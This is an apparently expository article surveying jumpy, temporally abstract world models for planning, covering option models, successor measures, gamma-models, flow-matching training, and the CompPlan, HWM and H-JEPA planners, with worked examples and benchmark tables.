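Suppose the cleaner follows a wall to the next doorway and each jump covers at most 32 steps. The first jump reaches this limit with a reward of 3. The second reaches the doorway after 10 more steps with a reward of 2. Together they cover 42 steps, and their combined reward is $3 + 0.99^{32} \times 2 = 4.45$. If the skill had stopped during the first jump, $a$ would be 0 and the formulas would return the first jump unchanged.

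The rule is exact if the state is complete and the skill's behaviour depends only on the current state. A skill that counts its own steps, for example to give up after a minute, breaks this condition unless the state includes the count. In a learned latent space the rule holds only approximately, so Luo and Li add a training term that pushes a long jump and its two halves towards the same value estimate.

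### Why the duration must depend on the end state

The 1999 model stores a separate discounted probability for every possible end state. A neural network can't do this for latent states, because there are infinitely many of them. The network instead predicts the end state and the duration as separate outputs, and the calculation is wrong if the predicted duration doesn't depend on the end state.

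In the kitchen example, the discount is $0.99^4 = 0.961$ for the kitchen and $0.99^{64} = 0.526$ for the hall, or 0.743 on average. The average value of the two end states is 5. Multiplying these averages gives

$$0.743 \times 5 = 3.72,$$

although the skill is worth 4.80. Both averages are correct, but their product ignores the fact that the quick outcome is also the good one. A planner that could choose another skill with a certain value of 4.5 would make the wrong choice.

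Multiplying the separate averages can also overestimate the skill's value. If the cleaner took 64 steps when it reached the kitchen and 4 when it gave up in the hall, the skill would be worth only 2.63, but the estimate would still be 3.72. In general, the error equals minus the covariance between the discount and the value of the end state.

Averaging the durations themselves gives 34 steps and an even lower value of 3.55. Luo and Li trained a network on a version of this example, and with the kitchen's value set to 10, its answer corresponds to a value of 4.21. The network learns durations on a logarithmic scale, so its typical duration is 17 steps instead of 34. This second error partly cancels the error from averaging. A network that received the end state as an input gave 4.80.

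In their main tests, Luo and Li measured the error in option backups, which estimate the value of running a skill and continuing from its end state, for one set of random skills and one set of useful ones. With random skills, the model that didn't take the end state as an input had up to 23.5 times the error of the most accurate model. With useful skills, it had 3.8 to 6.0 times the error. On PinPad, a game in which the agent has to activate pads in sequence, the model without this input solved 25% of episodes, while the best models solved about 90%.

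Luo and Li conclude that most of that gap arose because leaving out the end state disrupted the training of the latent states, not because of the averaging error. When they froze a trained model and retrained only its outputs for duration, reward and stopping, leaving out the end state made little difference to success on PinPad or two other tasks, where the starting state and the skill nearly determine the end state. The averaging error mattered directly in two tasks with risky shortcuts, where the same skill could end quickly and well or slowly and badly. In those tasks, a model without the end state solved 57% of episodes, compared with 86% for one that had it.

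### Rewards that grow out of nothing

A 64-step jump should agree with two consecutive 32-step jumps, so a model's long predictions can be trained on pairs of its own shorter ones. This bootstrapping made one of Luo and Li's models predict rewards of 485 million, the largest number its reward output could represent.

The cause lay in the latent states. Each consisted of eight groups of eight numbers, with each group summing to 1. For real observations, the encoder usually put most of a group's weight on one number. The jumpy model generated its end states in two small steps through this space and tended to produce more even mixtures. Its reward output was trained only on encoded real observations, so training never corrected its predictions for these mixtures.

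If the predicted reward is too high by $\mu$ in each half of a long jump, the target for the whole jump is too high by

$$(1 + \kappa)\,\mu,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average discount on the second half. For a first half of about 63 steps, $\kappa$ is 0.53, so the error grows by a factor of 1.53 with each doubling. Discounting can slow this growth but can't stop it. Real recordings don't correct the error either, because their end states lie in a different part of the latent space.

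Two tests on a failed model support this explanation. When Luo and Li gave the model encodings of real end states, its average reward error dropped from 485 million to 0.07 without retraining. When they kept its generated end states but replaced the reward output with a copy from early in training, the error dropped to 0.13.

Their main fix is to train the reward output on generated end states as well as real ones. None of the 15 runs with this change diverged. A second fix keeps the latent states on the surface of a sphere and moves along that surface, so generated states can't drift into the interior. With only the second fix, 2 of 12 runs still failed late in training. None of another 12 runs diverged when both fixes were used.

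The repairs did less for planning. At the end of training, the original model solved 37.5% of episodes across the four tasks, the model with the first repair solved 39.8%, and the model with both solved 41.2%. Choosing an earlier copy of the original model based on its results on validation episodes gave 48.2%. A simpler model that always trained its reward output on its own predicted end states stayed stable with the same bootstrapping and solved 54%.

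### One end state or a distribution

That simpler model predicts a single average end state for each skill, using one network evaluation. Most competing models sample from a distribution of end states, using two evaluations per sample.

In the main comparison, the simple model solved the most episodes across the four tasks (54.75%), using 256 evaluations per decision (64 candidate plans of four jumps each). The best sampling model solved 53.29% with 4,096 evaluations. A one-step model solved about 37% with either 256 or 4,096.

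A single prediction suited these conditions because the recordings contained complete runs of each skill, and a skill started in a given state nearly always had the same result. The average end state was therefore close to the real one. But if a skill can end on either side of a pillar, the average end state is inside the pillar.

The two tasks with risky shortcuts were meant to show when sampling is worth the extra computation. The table compares the single-prediction model with the sampling model that had both repairs.

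| Measure | Single prediction | Sampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error in predicted reward | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| Solved, planning again after every action | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Solved, running each skill until it stops | 95.2% | 86.3% |

The sampling model predicted rewards more accurately than the single-prediction model but solved fewer episodes. With planning after every action, its success rate rose by 10 points when the planner averaged four samples per plan instead of using one. But the single-prediction model also improved by 7 points, although its four samples should have been identical, so some of the sampling model's gain may be chance. Luo and Li recommend sampling for tasks in which a skill can have several distinct outcomes. The argument for sampling is sound, and a planner that needs the probability of each outcome must use it, but these success rates do not yet support sampling as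 the better way to choose actions.

The sampling model also did better when it was trained on recordings of at most 16 steps and had to predict 128 steps ahead. On a four-room task, its error in predicted reward was 0.193, compared with 0.233 for the single-prediction model. However, a planner can avoid such long jumps by chaining shorter ones. On PinPad, a model that chained 16-step jumps like those in its training solved 91% of episodes, while the sampling model solved 43% using extrapolated jumps.

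### A planner is limited by its skills

Luo and Li gave every model the same two libraries of eight skills. One library contained random controllers, and the other contained useful skills, such as heading for a particular pad. The four tasks were the four-room grid, PinPad, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. With random controllers, none of the eight types of model solved any episode of PinPad or Sokoban.

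The average success across all four tasks separates the benefit of the skills from that of the jumps:

| Model | Random controllers | Useful skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-step | 7.5% | 36.4% |
| Jumpy, single prediction | 10.7% | 54.4% |

Useful skills made the larger difference, even for a one-step model that could look only eight actions ahead. Jumping added about 3 percentage points with random controllers and 18 with useful skills.

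The useful skills also lasted longer, which could have explained part of their benefit. To check this, Luo and Li separated the four skills in the useful library that only moved in a fixed direction from the four that headed for subgoals. On PinPad, both kinds lasted about 56 steps. With only the directional skills, the planner solved no episodes. As the researchers added the subgoal skills one at a time, success rose to 90%, while the average duration hardly changed.

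In Sokoban, a single subgoal skill usually pushed one box onto a target, but it often left another box stuck in a corner, where no skill could free it. Planning raised the share of solved puzzles from 3% with one skill to about 10%, and no model did much better.

Adding one missing skill can greatly raise an agent's success rate. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that learns skills and a model of them together. When the researchers moved the agent to an unfamiliar starting place in the Atari game Private Eye, its success rates on three goals it had already mastered fell to 2%, 1% and 26%. They then taught it one new skill, getting from the new place back to the usual start. With no further training, it reached each of the three goals in every attempt.

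When no existing skill achieves a new goal reliably, AgentOWL prompts a language model for an intermediate goal that existing skills can already reach. The new skill then only has to get from there to the new goal. This works best if the goals come in order of difficulty, and the system needs a list of objects and positions instead of images. Because the skills and the model are learned together, a skill that improves no longer does what its model predicts. AgentOWL therefore discards training episodes that contain skills which are still changing.

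### What the planner's state can leave out

AgentOWL's model predicts only which goals the agent will have achieved when a skill stops. That is too little information to start the next jump, since another skill's result may depend on the player's exact position. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore use states from earlier experience to sample a full state that fits the predicted goals. This is an approximation, because the skill may not actually produce the sampled state.

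How much detail the next jump needs depends on the skills. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, give the example of driving to a shop. A driver choosing whether to turn left needs to know which lane the car is in, but a driver choosing between whole trips only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is, because the skill of driving there handles lanes and speed.

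To make this precise, they put two histories in the same group if the same skills are available after both, and if each of these skills gives

- the same expected reward
- the same discounted probability of ending in each group, calculated as in the 1999 option model.

A grouping of states that works for a set of skills provably also works when the planner must run those skills in fixed-length chains. Longer chains may allow larger groups and never require smaller ones. The proof doesn't cover a long skill that does something new. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* gives the example of a state that records only that a book is on the table. That state may be enough for one task, but a particular grasping skill may also require information about whether the gripper can reach the book.

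In an experiment with a four-legged robot in a maze, Huang and colleagues limited how much information the planner's state could hold. As they tightened the limit, planning with 5-step skills failed first and planning with 20-step skills last. A state for 20-step skills with at most 56 bits of information gave the robot's position more accurately than a state for 5-step skills with up to 121 bits. The state for 20-step skills left out much of the information about joint angles and speeds, which the skill's own policy still read from the sensors.

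The full system planned with these jumps and used no value function. On six navigation and manipulation tasks, it solved 60% of episodes on average, while the best of six methods without a world model solved 71%. In the larger maze for the four-legged robot, the figures were 49% and 91%.

### Events inside a jump

A planner can evaluate a jump only from the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues' planner counted reward only at the landing points, so it would have missed anything good or bad that happened in the nine steps before each one. Luo and Li's model outputs a reward that covers the whole jump, but only as a single number for one reward function. If the cleaner's reward counts only dust, a jump in which it hits a vase can still have a high reward.

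A designer who knows in advance that collisions matter can add a sixth output for them and combine it across jumps in the same way as the end-of-episode output, but this doesn't help with events that nobody anticipated.

The agent itself still sees everything during a skill and can react. Sutton and colleagues show that, if its value estimates are right, an agent can improve on its original plan by interrupting a skill when another choice has become more valuable. In Luo and Li's experiments, however, the agent solved more episodes with all eight types of model when it ran each skill to its end than when it replanned after every action. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 18 percentage points, and the agent needed about one twenty-sixth as many model evaluations per episode. A plausible reason is that small errors in the value estimates made the agent switch between skills before any of them had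 achieved anything.

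## Learning long jumps from single steps, and planning over policies

Luo and Li's model outputs one accumulated reward per jump, so its designer has to define the reward before training. Jumps that end at a random moment remove this requirement. If a program samples many such jumps for one policy, the end states are spread over the whole journey, and a planner can check them afterwards for dust, collisions or anything else a state reveals. A model can also learn these jumps from single recorded steps, even if the recordings contain no long journeys.

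### The state at a random stopping time

Suppose the cleaner follows a policy $\pi$, and after every step an imaginary process halts with probability $1-\gamma$. The successor measure is the probability distribution of the state at the moment of halting:

$$m^\pi_\gamma(X \mid s, a) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(S_n \in X).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the first action, $S_n$ is the state after $n$ steps, and $X$ is any set of states, such as all positions in the kitchen. This is Dayan's successor representation, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1 and extended to continuous states.

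With $\gamma = 0.99$ the mean jump is 100 steps, but the lengths vary widely. A jump ends within $n$ steps with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. About 10% of jumps end within 10 steps, half end within 69, and 5% last about 300 steps or longer.

A sampled end state has no time stamp, but a planner can estimate values without one. The value of an action is the average reward at the halting state, multiplied by the mean length of the jump:

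$$Q^\pi_\gamma(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(S^+)\big], \qquad S^+ \sim m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

If the cleaner gets a reward of 1 for every step in the kitchen and 40% of the sampled states are in the kitchen, the value is 40.

Farebrother and colleagues note that the halting process preserves expected totals but not statistics of whole journeys. For example, a policy that touches the vase for one step in every run and a policy that leans on it for ten steps in one run out of ten produce about the same share of vase states. The samples also rarely include brief events. A collision that happens only at step 50 appears in about 0.6% of samples.

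### Learning from one step at a time

The direct way to learn the successor measure is to run the policy, stop at random and record where it stopped. This requires new recordings for every policy. The alternative is to use a Bellman equation:

$$m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid S', A')\big],$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $S'$, and $A'$ is the action that the policy chooses there. With probability $1-\gamma$, the jump ends at the next state. Otherwise, it has the same distribution as a new jump from that state.

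Training therefore needs only recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. These can come from a policy other than $\pi$, because the model takes the first action as an input and $\pi$ chooses all the later ones.

Suppose the cleaner's policy moves it from the dock to the hall in one step and to the kitchen in the next, where it stays. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the untrained model predict that the cleaner never moves. Each round applies the Bellman equation once to all three states.

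| Start | Untrained | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | dock | hall | hall 10%, kitchen 90% |
| Hall | hall | kitchen | kitchen |
| Kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

After one round, the prediction from the hall is correct, but the prediction from the dock doesn't yet include the kitchen. It does after the second round, because its target then contains the corrected prediction from the hall. No single recording has to show the whole trip; one could show the cleaner going from the dock to the hall, and another from the hall to the kitchen.

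The model's prediction from the kitchen was right from the start. If the untrained model had instead predicted the dock from the kitchen, 90% of that mistake would remain after one round and 81% after two. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would take about 460 rounds to reduce the mistake to 1% of its original size.

### Gamma-models and geometric horizon models

In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) turned this equation into a method for training neural networks that generate states. They called such a network a γ-model.

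A γ-model with $\gamma = 0.99$ samples a distant state in one pass through the network. A one-step model needs a 299-step rollout to cover 95% of the same distribution. A γ-model with a smaller discount factor can cover it in fewer steps than the one-step model if a program chains its jumps and weights the results. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes 29 jumps, where the first has a weight of 0.1 and each later jump has 0.9 times the weight of the one before.

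Janner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that no choice of $\gamma$ can remove. Errors build up during training when jumps are long, because the model learns mostly from its own predictions, and in use when jumps are short, because the program has to chain more jumps.

Their control experiments tested only short jumps, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and a mean jump of five steps. Using the model to improve the value estimates of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm made the agent learn about twice as fast, with the same final performance. The evidence for 100-step jumps was a set of plots for a simulated pendulum.

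In *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) renamed these models geometric horizon models, after the geometric distribution of the jump lengths. They proved that a version of the training converges to the correct distribution when the number of states is finite. They also chained jumps that follow different policies, so a planner could evaluate "go right, then go up" without training a model for that combination.

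They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with four policies, one for each direction. The robot earned a reward only near a randomly placed target. One planner valued each policy as if the robot would follow it for the rest of the episode, and it succeeded about half the time. If the target lies diagonally ahead, none of the four straight paths crosses it, so all four policies look worthless.

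A planner that considered chains of two policies succeeded almost every time. It was the only one to reach the target in 50.8% of the tests, while the simpler planner was the only one to do so in 0.4%. The jumps were still short, averaging five or ten steps.

### Why bootstrapped generators drift

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the model itself generates 99 of every 100 training targets, and only one is a recorded state. Suppose the network reproduces its targets with a constant shift of $b$. The shifted predictions become new targets, and the total shift grows towards

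$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} = 100\,b.$$

A shift of one millimetre would eventually become ten centimetres. Errors in different directions can partly cancel, so this is a pessimistic case. Still, *Temporal Difference Flows* reports that earlier models struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps.

That paper's remedy uses flow matching, a method for training a network to generate samples. The network learns a velocity $v_t(x)$ for every point $x$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1. Here $t$ measures progress in generating one sample, not time in the environment. To generate a sample, the program draws a random starting point from a bell curve and moves it at these velocities until $t = 1$.

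The training program draws a starting point $x_0$ and a real example $x_1$, then picks a random point on the straight line between them. It trains the network to output the velocity along the line at that point, $x_1 - x_0$.

Suppose half the real examples are at position −10 and half at 10. Near $t = 0$, lines to both positions pass through the centre, so the network learns an average velocity near zero there. A little later, most lines that pass to the right of the centre lead to 10, so the velocity there points right. Half the samples therefore end up near each position, with almost none in between.

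The obvious way to bootstrap is to let an older copy of the network generate an end state and then treat it as a real example, with a new starting point and a new straight line. *Temporal Difference Flows* instead trains the network to match the older copy's velocities:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v_t(x_t \mid s,a) - (s'-x_0)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v_t(\hat x_t \mid s,a) - \bar v_t(\hat x_t \mid s',a')\big\|^2.$$

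The first part trains the network to generate the recorded next state $s'$, using points $x_t$ on the straight line from $x_0$ to $s'$. The second part uses the older copy of the network, $\bar v$. Running this copy on the next state and action up to time $t$ gives the point $\hat x_t$, and the new network learns to match the older copy's velocity at that point. The two parts have the same weights as the two parts of the Bellman equation.

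This makes the training signal less noisy. In the obvious method, many lines with different velocities can pass through the same point, so the target there changes from one draw to the next. The older copy has already averaged these velocities. *Temporal Difference Flows* proves that the obvious method adds noise proportional to $\gamma^2$ to each update. That factor only rises from 0.64 at $\gamma = 0.8$ to 0.98 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so most of the trouble at long horizons probably comes from repeating noisy updates, which the proof doesn't cover.

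In the experiments, the models predicted the behaviour of trained policies from 10 million transitions collected by an unrelated exploration policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the resulting value estimates at $\gamma = 0.99$. GAN and VAE are the generators that Janner's and Thakoor's groups used earlier.

| Simulated system | GAN | VAE | Flow, obvious method | Flow, matched velocities |
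|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point in a maze | 1,257 | 1,822 | 356 | 9 |
| Walker | 3,691 | 2,458 | 225 | 28 |
| Cheetah | 2,463 | 1,284 | 229 | 135 |
| Quadruped | 2,635 | 1,156 | 525 | 142 |

The last two columns are the cleanest comparison because both models use the same network design. Matching velocities reduced the error by 41% to 98%.

A planner also used the models to choose actions. At every step, it compared 256 policies from the forward-backward method and followed the best one. This raised returns by about 30% over the single policy that forward-backward selects for the task. When the planner instead ranked the policies by forward-backward's own value estimates, returns fell on average.

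### Tying short and long horizons together

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, which Farebrother and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines these flows with Thakoor's chains of policies in a planner called CompPlan. CompPlan uses one network that takes the discount factor and a code for the policy as inputs, so the same network can predict 20 steps ahead for one policy and 200 steps ahead for another.

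Long horizons are still the hardest to learn. The new training loss therefore builds a long jump from a shorter one with discount factor $\beta < \gamma$:

$$m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid S',A')\big] + \gamma c\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid S^+,A^+)\big], \qquad c = \frac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $S^+$ is the end of a short jump from $S'$, and $A^+$ is the policy's action there. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.9$, $c$ is 0.9. The long jump then ends at the next state $S'$ with probability 0.01, ends at $S^+$ with probability 0.099, and continues as a new long jump from $S^+$ with probability 0.891.

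The new long jump starts 11 steps later on average, rather than one step later as in the original equation, so correct predictions can spread backwards faster. The loss has three parts, one for each of these weights, and each part compares velocities as before.

The disadvantage is that $S^+$ is itself a prediction. If it is wrong, the long jump learns from a state that the policy would not have reached. Farebrother and colleagues therefore used the three-part loss for only a quarter of each training batch in maze tasks and for a smaller share in cube tasks. The rest used the original two-part loss.

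### A theorem for chaining policies

The planner needs the value of a sequence such as "head for the hall, then head for the kitchen". The theorem assumes that the agent switches from policy $k$ to the next one with a fixed probability $\alpha_k$ at every step and keeps the last policy for good. The agent continues with policy $k$ for another step only if the process neither halts nor switches, which has probability

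$$\beta_k = \gamma\,(1-\alpha_k).$$

The program samples a first jump with discount factor $\beta_1$ under the first policy. From the state where it lands, it samples a second jump with $\beta_2$ under the second policy, and so on. This gives the states $S_1, \dots, S_n$. Policy $k$ ends in a switch instead of a halt with probability $c_k = (\gamma-\beta_k)/(1-\beta_k)$. The theorem states that the successor measure of the whole sequence is a mixture of the distributions of these states, with weights

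$$w_k = c_1\, c_2 \cdots c_{k-1}\,(1-c_k).$$

Take two policies with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a switching probability of 0.02. Then $\beta_1 = 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.9702$, and since the agent never leaves the second policy, $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and $c_2 = 0$. The weights are

$$w_1 = 1 - c_1 = \frac{0.01}{0.0298} \approx 0.34, \qquad w_2 = c_1 = \frac{0.0198}{0.0298} \approx 0.66.$$

At each step under the first policy, the process halts with probability 0.01 and otherwise switches with probability 0.0198. It halts before switching in 34% of cases, so 34% of the end states are reached under the first policy.

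The value estimate is the weighted sum of the rewards at the sampled states, divided by $1-\gamma$. Suppose the first sampled state is in the hall, where the reward is 0, and the second is in the kitchen, where it is 1. This pair gives $100 \times (0.34 \times 0 + 0.66 \times 1) = 66$, and the program averages the results from many such pairs. If the model is correct, the estimate is right on average for any reward that depends on the state.

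Constant switching probabilities keep the theorem simple. The chance of switching doesn't depend on how long a policy has been running, so the state doesn't have to record that time. But real skills don't end with the same probability at every step. If the mean jump is 50 steps, about a third of the sampled jumps end within 20 steps, and the cleaner may still be far from the hall when the second policy takes over. For future work, Farebrother and colleagues suggest switching probabilities that depend on the state.

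Several older methods are special cases of this one. If $\alpha_k = 1$ for every policy, each policy runs for a single step, and the method becomes ordinary step-by-step planning. If all policies share one switching probability, it becomes Thakoor's method.

### The planning loop

In the experiments, every policy aimed for a particular state, so a plan was a list of subgoals. At each step, CompPlan works as follows:

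1. It proposes lists of subgoals by chaining the model's own jumps. In the mazes, these jumps follow the policy that heads for the final goal. In the cube tasks, they follow the behaviour in the recordings.
2. For each list, it draws a first action from the first policy.
3. It samples chains of jumps through the subgoals and uses the theorem's weights to estimate the value of that action and list.
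4. It executes the first action of the best candidate and plans again.

In the mazes, most plans had five policies with mean jumps of 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 steps. The planner scored 256 candidates with 256 samples each, and each jump took 20 passes through the network. That comes to about 6.5 million passes per decision.

The planner can save time by planning only every fifth step. This made little difference for most policies, but one type dropped from 39% to 0% on the four-cube task.

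The choice of the first action had a large effect for some policy types. When the planner chose only the subgoals and let the first policy pick its action at random, one type fell from 73% to 5% on three cubes, and another fell from 73% to 24% in the large maze. Both types' actions varied widely, so part of CompPlan's benefit comes from selecting a good action from a policy that often produces bad ones.

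### Results on OGBench

OGBench is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent learns from recordings alone. Farebrother and colleagues tested five kinds of policy on three mazes for a four-legged robot and four tasks in which a robot arm arranges one to four cubes. The table shows success rates for the two hardest settings, first for the policy on its own and then with CompPlan.

| How the policy was trained | Giant maze, alone | Giant maze, planned | Four cubes, alone | Four cubes, planned |
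|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrastive value estimates | 16% | 29% | 0% | 39% |
| Values of the recorded behaviour | 0% | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| Values of its own behaviour | 0% | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Imitation | 0% | 3% | 0% | 76% |
| Two-level imitation | 42% | 79% | 24% | 67% |

With four cubes, planning made nearly useless policies fairly reliable. Plain imitation never succeeded alone but gave the best result with the planner, probably because the task splits into short moves. The same kind of policy succeeded 90% of the time with a single cube, and the planner only had to put such moves in the right order.

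In the giant maze, three kinds of policy succeeded at most 3% of the time even with planning, although two of them had improved greatly in the large maze. Poor subgoals don't fully explain this, because proposing them from the recorded behaviour didn't help either. A sequence of policies can't get the robot through the maze if none of them can get it round the next few corners. In one of the five giant-maze tasks, planning even lowered the contrastive policy's success rate, from 50% to 23%.

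CompPlan also did better than methods that learn a hierarchy during training. With the two-level imitation policies, it solved 67% of the four-cube episodes. SHARSA, a leading hierarchical method that trains similar policies, solved 9%, and HIQL, an older one, solved none. In the giant maze, CompPlan scored 79%, SHARSA 56% and HIQL 65%. CompPlan had no advantage on the medium maze, where HIQL reached 96%.

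On the long tasks, CompPlan's success rate was 201% higher than a one-step planner's. This comparison overstates the benefit of jumping, because CompPlan's last jump covers the distant future, while the one-step planner counted only the rewards within its rollout and, unlike Dreamer or MuZero, had no value function for later ones. A fairer test of chaining is against a planner that used the same long jumps but committed to one policy at a time, and CompPlan's success rate was 89% higher than that planner's.

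### More accurate predictions, similar plans

The loss that ties the horizons together made long-horizon predictions more accurate. Farebrother and colleagues trained models with and without it and measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real end states at a mean horizon of 200 steps. For one policy in the giant maze, adding the loss reduced the distance by 28%, from 7.29 to 5.25, and fewer predicted paths went through walls. For the two-level policy on two cubes, it reduced the distance by 33%.

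Planning hardly improved, with a relative gain in success of 5% averaged over all tasks and policies. The policy with the 28% reduction went from 1% to 2% success in the giant maze, and the two-level policy's success on two cubes fell from 84% to 77%.

Farebrother and colleagues explain this by noting that the planner mostly used jumps of 50 to 100 steps, where the model was already accurate without the extra loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because most maze plans ended with a jump of 200 steps on average, the horizon at which they had measured the improvement. Another likely reason is that a planner only needs to rank its candidates correctly. If the model places every end state half a metre too far to the left, the best plan may still come first.

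### Given states and learned ones

CompPlan's jumps start and end in states that the simulator provides. For the four-legged robot, these include positions, joint angles and speeds, so nothing important is hidden, which the chaining theorem requires. If each state contained only the robot's position, the model would have to predict the second jump without the robot's speed, just as the frame model had to predict without the digit's direction. The theorem's correct weights would then be applied to incorrect states. Farebrother and colleagues leave learned latent spaces to future work.

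Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They used jumps to generate training goals rather than to plan. Their policies learned by imitating recordings of short trips through a maze and then had to make long trips. Adding distant goals from a geometric horizon model to the training data should help, but only if the model can combine trips from different recordings.

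For images, the researchers first trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from that vector. They then trained a model to predict jumps between these vectors. The table shows the average success of the policies.

| How the jump model learned | Coordinates | Images |
|---|---:|---:|
| No generated goals | 31% | 29% |
| From recorded future states only | 37% | 40% |
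| By bootstrapping from the next state | 45% | 33% |
| From recorded future states and bootstrapping | 79% | 56% |

With coordinates, pure bootstrapping helped more than recorded futures, because only bootstrapping can join separate trips. With images, recorded futures helped more, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of bootstrapping in an approximate space with many dimensions. The two columns also differ in what is being controlled, which is a moving point in the first and a four-legged robot in the second. The best method, which worked in both cases, trains on a recorded state some steps ahead and bootstraps from there, so more of its targets are real.

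This is good evidence that long jumps can work in a learned space, but it doesn't show that they can be chained there, because the program made only one jump for each goal. The autoencoder also learned only to reproduce the current image, which doesn't require retaining information about the past. Lawson and colleagues name partially observable robot tasks as an open question. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) allows the jump length to follow any distribution, and it also leaves images to later work. It reports that scarce data can cause its model to predict states outside the range of the recordings.

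Other latent models cover only part of what CompPlan does. TD-JEPA bootstraps in a learned space, but it predicts sums, which can't serve as the starting state for another jump. Luo and Li chained jumps between learned latent states, and in their experiments a simpler model that predicts one average end state solved more episodes than the sampling models.

The remaining difficulty is training the state and the long jumps together. An encoder trained on the two-part loss could collapse, because nothing in that loss prevents it. A fixed simulator state doesn't have this problem, because training can't make it easier to predict.

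## Planning with a stack of models at different time scales

CompPlan's jumps start and end in states that a simulator provides. Two planners from 2026, HWM and H-JEPA, instead chain jumps between latent states that a network computes from camera images. Each has a coarse model that makes long jumps and a fine model that makes short ones. The coarse model's predictions become targets for the planner that uses the fine model.

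### Predicting the encoded future

Both planners rely on joint-embedding prediction, the approach that gives TD-JEPA part of its name. An encoder $E$ turns each image into a latent state, and a predictor $F$ learns to predict the latent state of a later image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \big\| F(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2.$$

No decoder reconstructs the image, and the encoder produces the targets, so the loss doesn't prevent collapse. In a test in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), an encoder trained on this loss alone gave essentially the same vector for every position of a moving dot.

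One safeguard is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images. Another is to add a training term that keeps the states spread out. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses a term called SIGReg, which projects a batch of states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. Identical states would form a single spike and incur a large penalty.

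### From long jumps to single actions

The goal is an image, for example a photograph taken in the kitchen. With two levels, one round of planning works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states.
2. The coarse planner searches over sequences of a few macro-actions for the one whose last predicted state is closest to the goal.
3. The first predicted state of that sequence, perhaps a place in the hall, becomes the subgoal.
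4. The fine planner searches over sequences of single actions for the one whose last predicted state is closest to the subgoal.
5. The cleaner executes the first few actions and takes a new image, and both planners start again.

With three levels, the middle planner receives a subgoal from the top and passes its own first predicted state down.

In most of its tests, HWM searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws random sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best few, fits a new curve to them and repeats. H-JEPA starts from random sequences and improves them by gradient descent.

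CompPlan also plans through subgoals, but it needs trained policies that can head for them. HWM and H-JEPA use the fine model to work out the actions, so they need only recordings of images and actions, without policies or rewards.

### HWM: two models, one latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM in April 2026. HWM's two models share one encoder, so the fine planner can compare its predictions directly with the coarse planner's subgoal.

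The coarse model needs an input that represents a whole stretch of actions, and HWM learns one. During training, the program picks a few moments in a recording as waypoints. A small network compresses the actions between two waypoints into a macro-action, which is four numbers for the robot arm. The coarse model uses the state at one waypoint and the macro-action to predict the state at the next waypoint. Both networks train together on the prediction error, so the macro-action has to contain whatever determines where the actions lead.

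The earlier DeepMind robot arm had a network that turned skill codes back into motor commands. HWM has no such network. It uses the macro-action only to help find a subgoal, and the fine planner then searches for actions that reach it.

The researchers tested HWM on a real robot arm, on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into a target position), and in mazes with layouts absent from the training data. In each case, they compared it with a flat planner that used only a fine model.

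| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robot arm, pick and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm, pick and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes, short routes | 100% | 100% |
| New mazes, medium routes | 84% | 95% |
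| New mazes, long routes | 44% | 83% |

HWM's gain grows with the distance to the goal, as expected if long rollouts and long searches are the problem. Model size doesn't explain the gain, since on Push-T with the goal 75 steps away, a flat model with 98 million parameters solved 15% of tasks and HWM solved 61% with 94 million. The last row of the table is less certain, because another comparison in the same paper gives 63% for a flat maze model about the same size as the one that scored 44%. Using the 63% figure would cut HWM's lead in the maze by about half.

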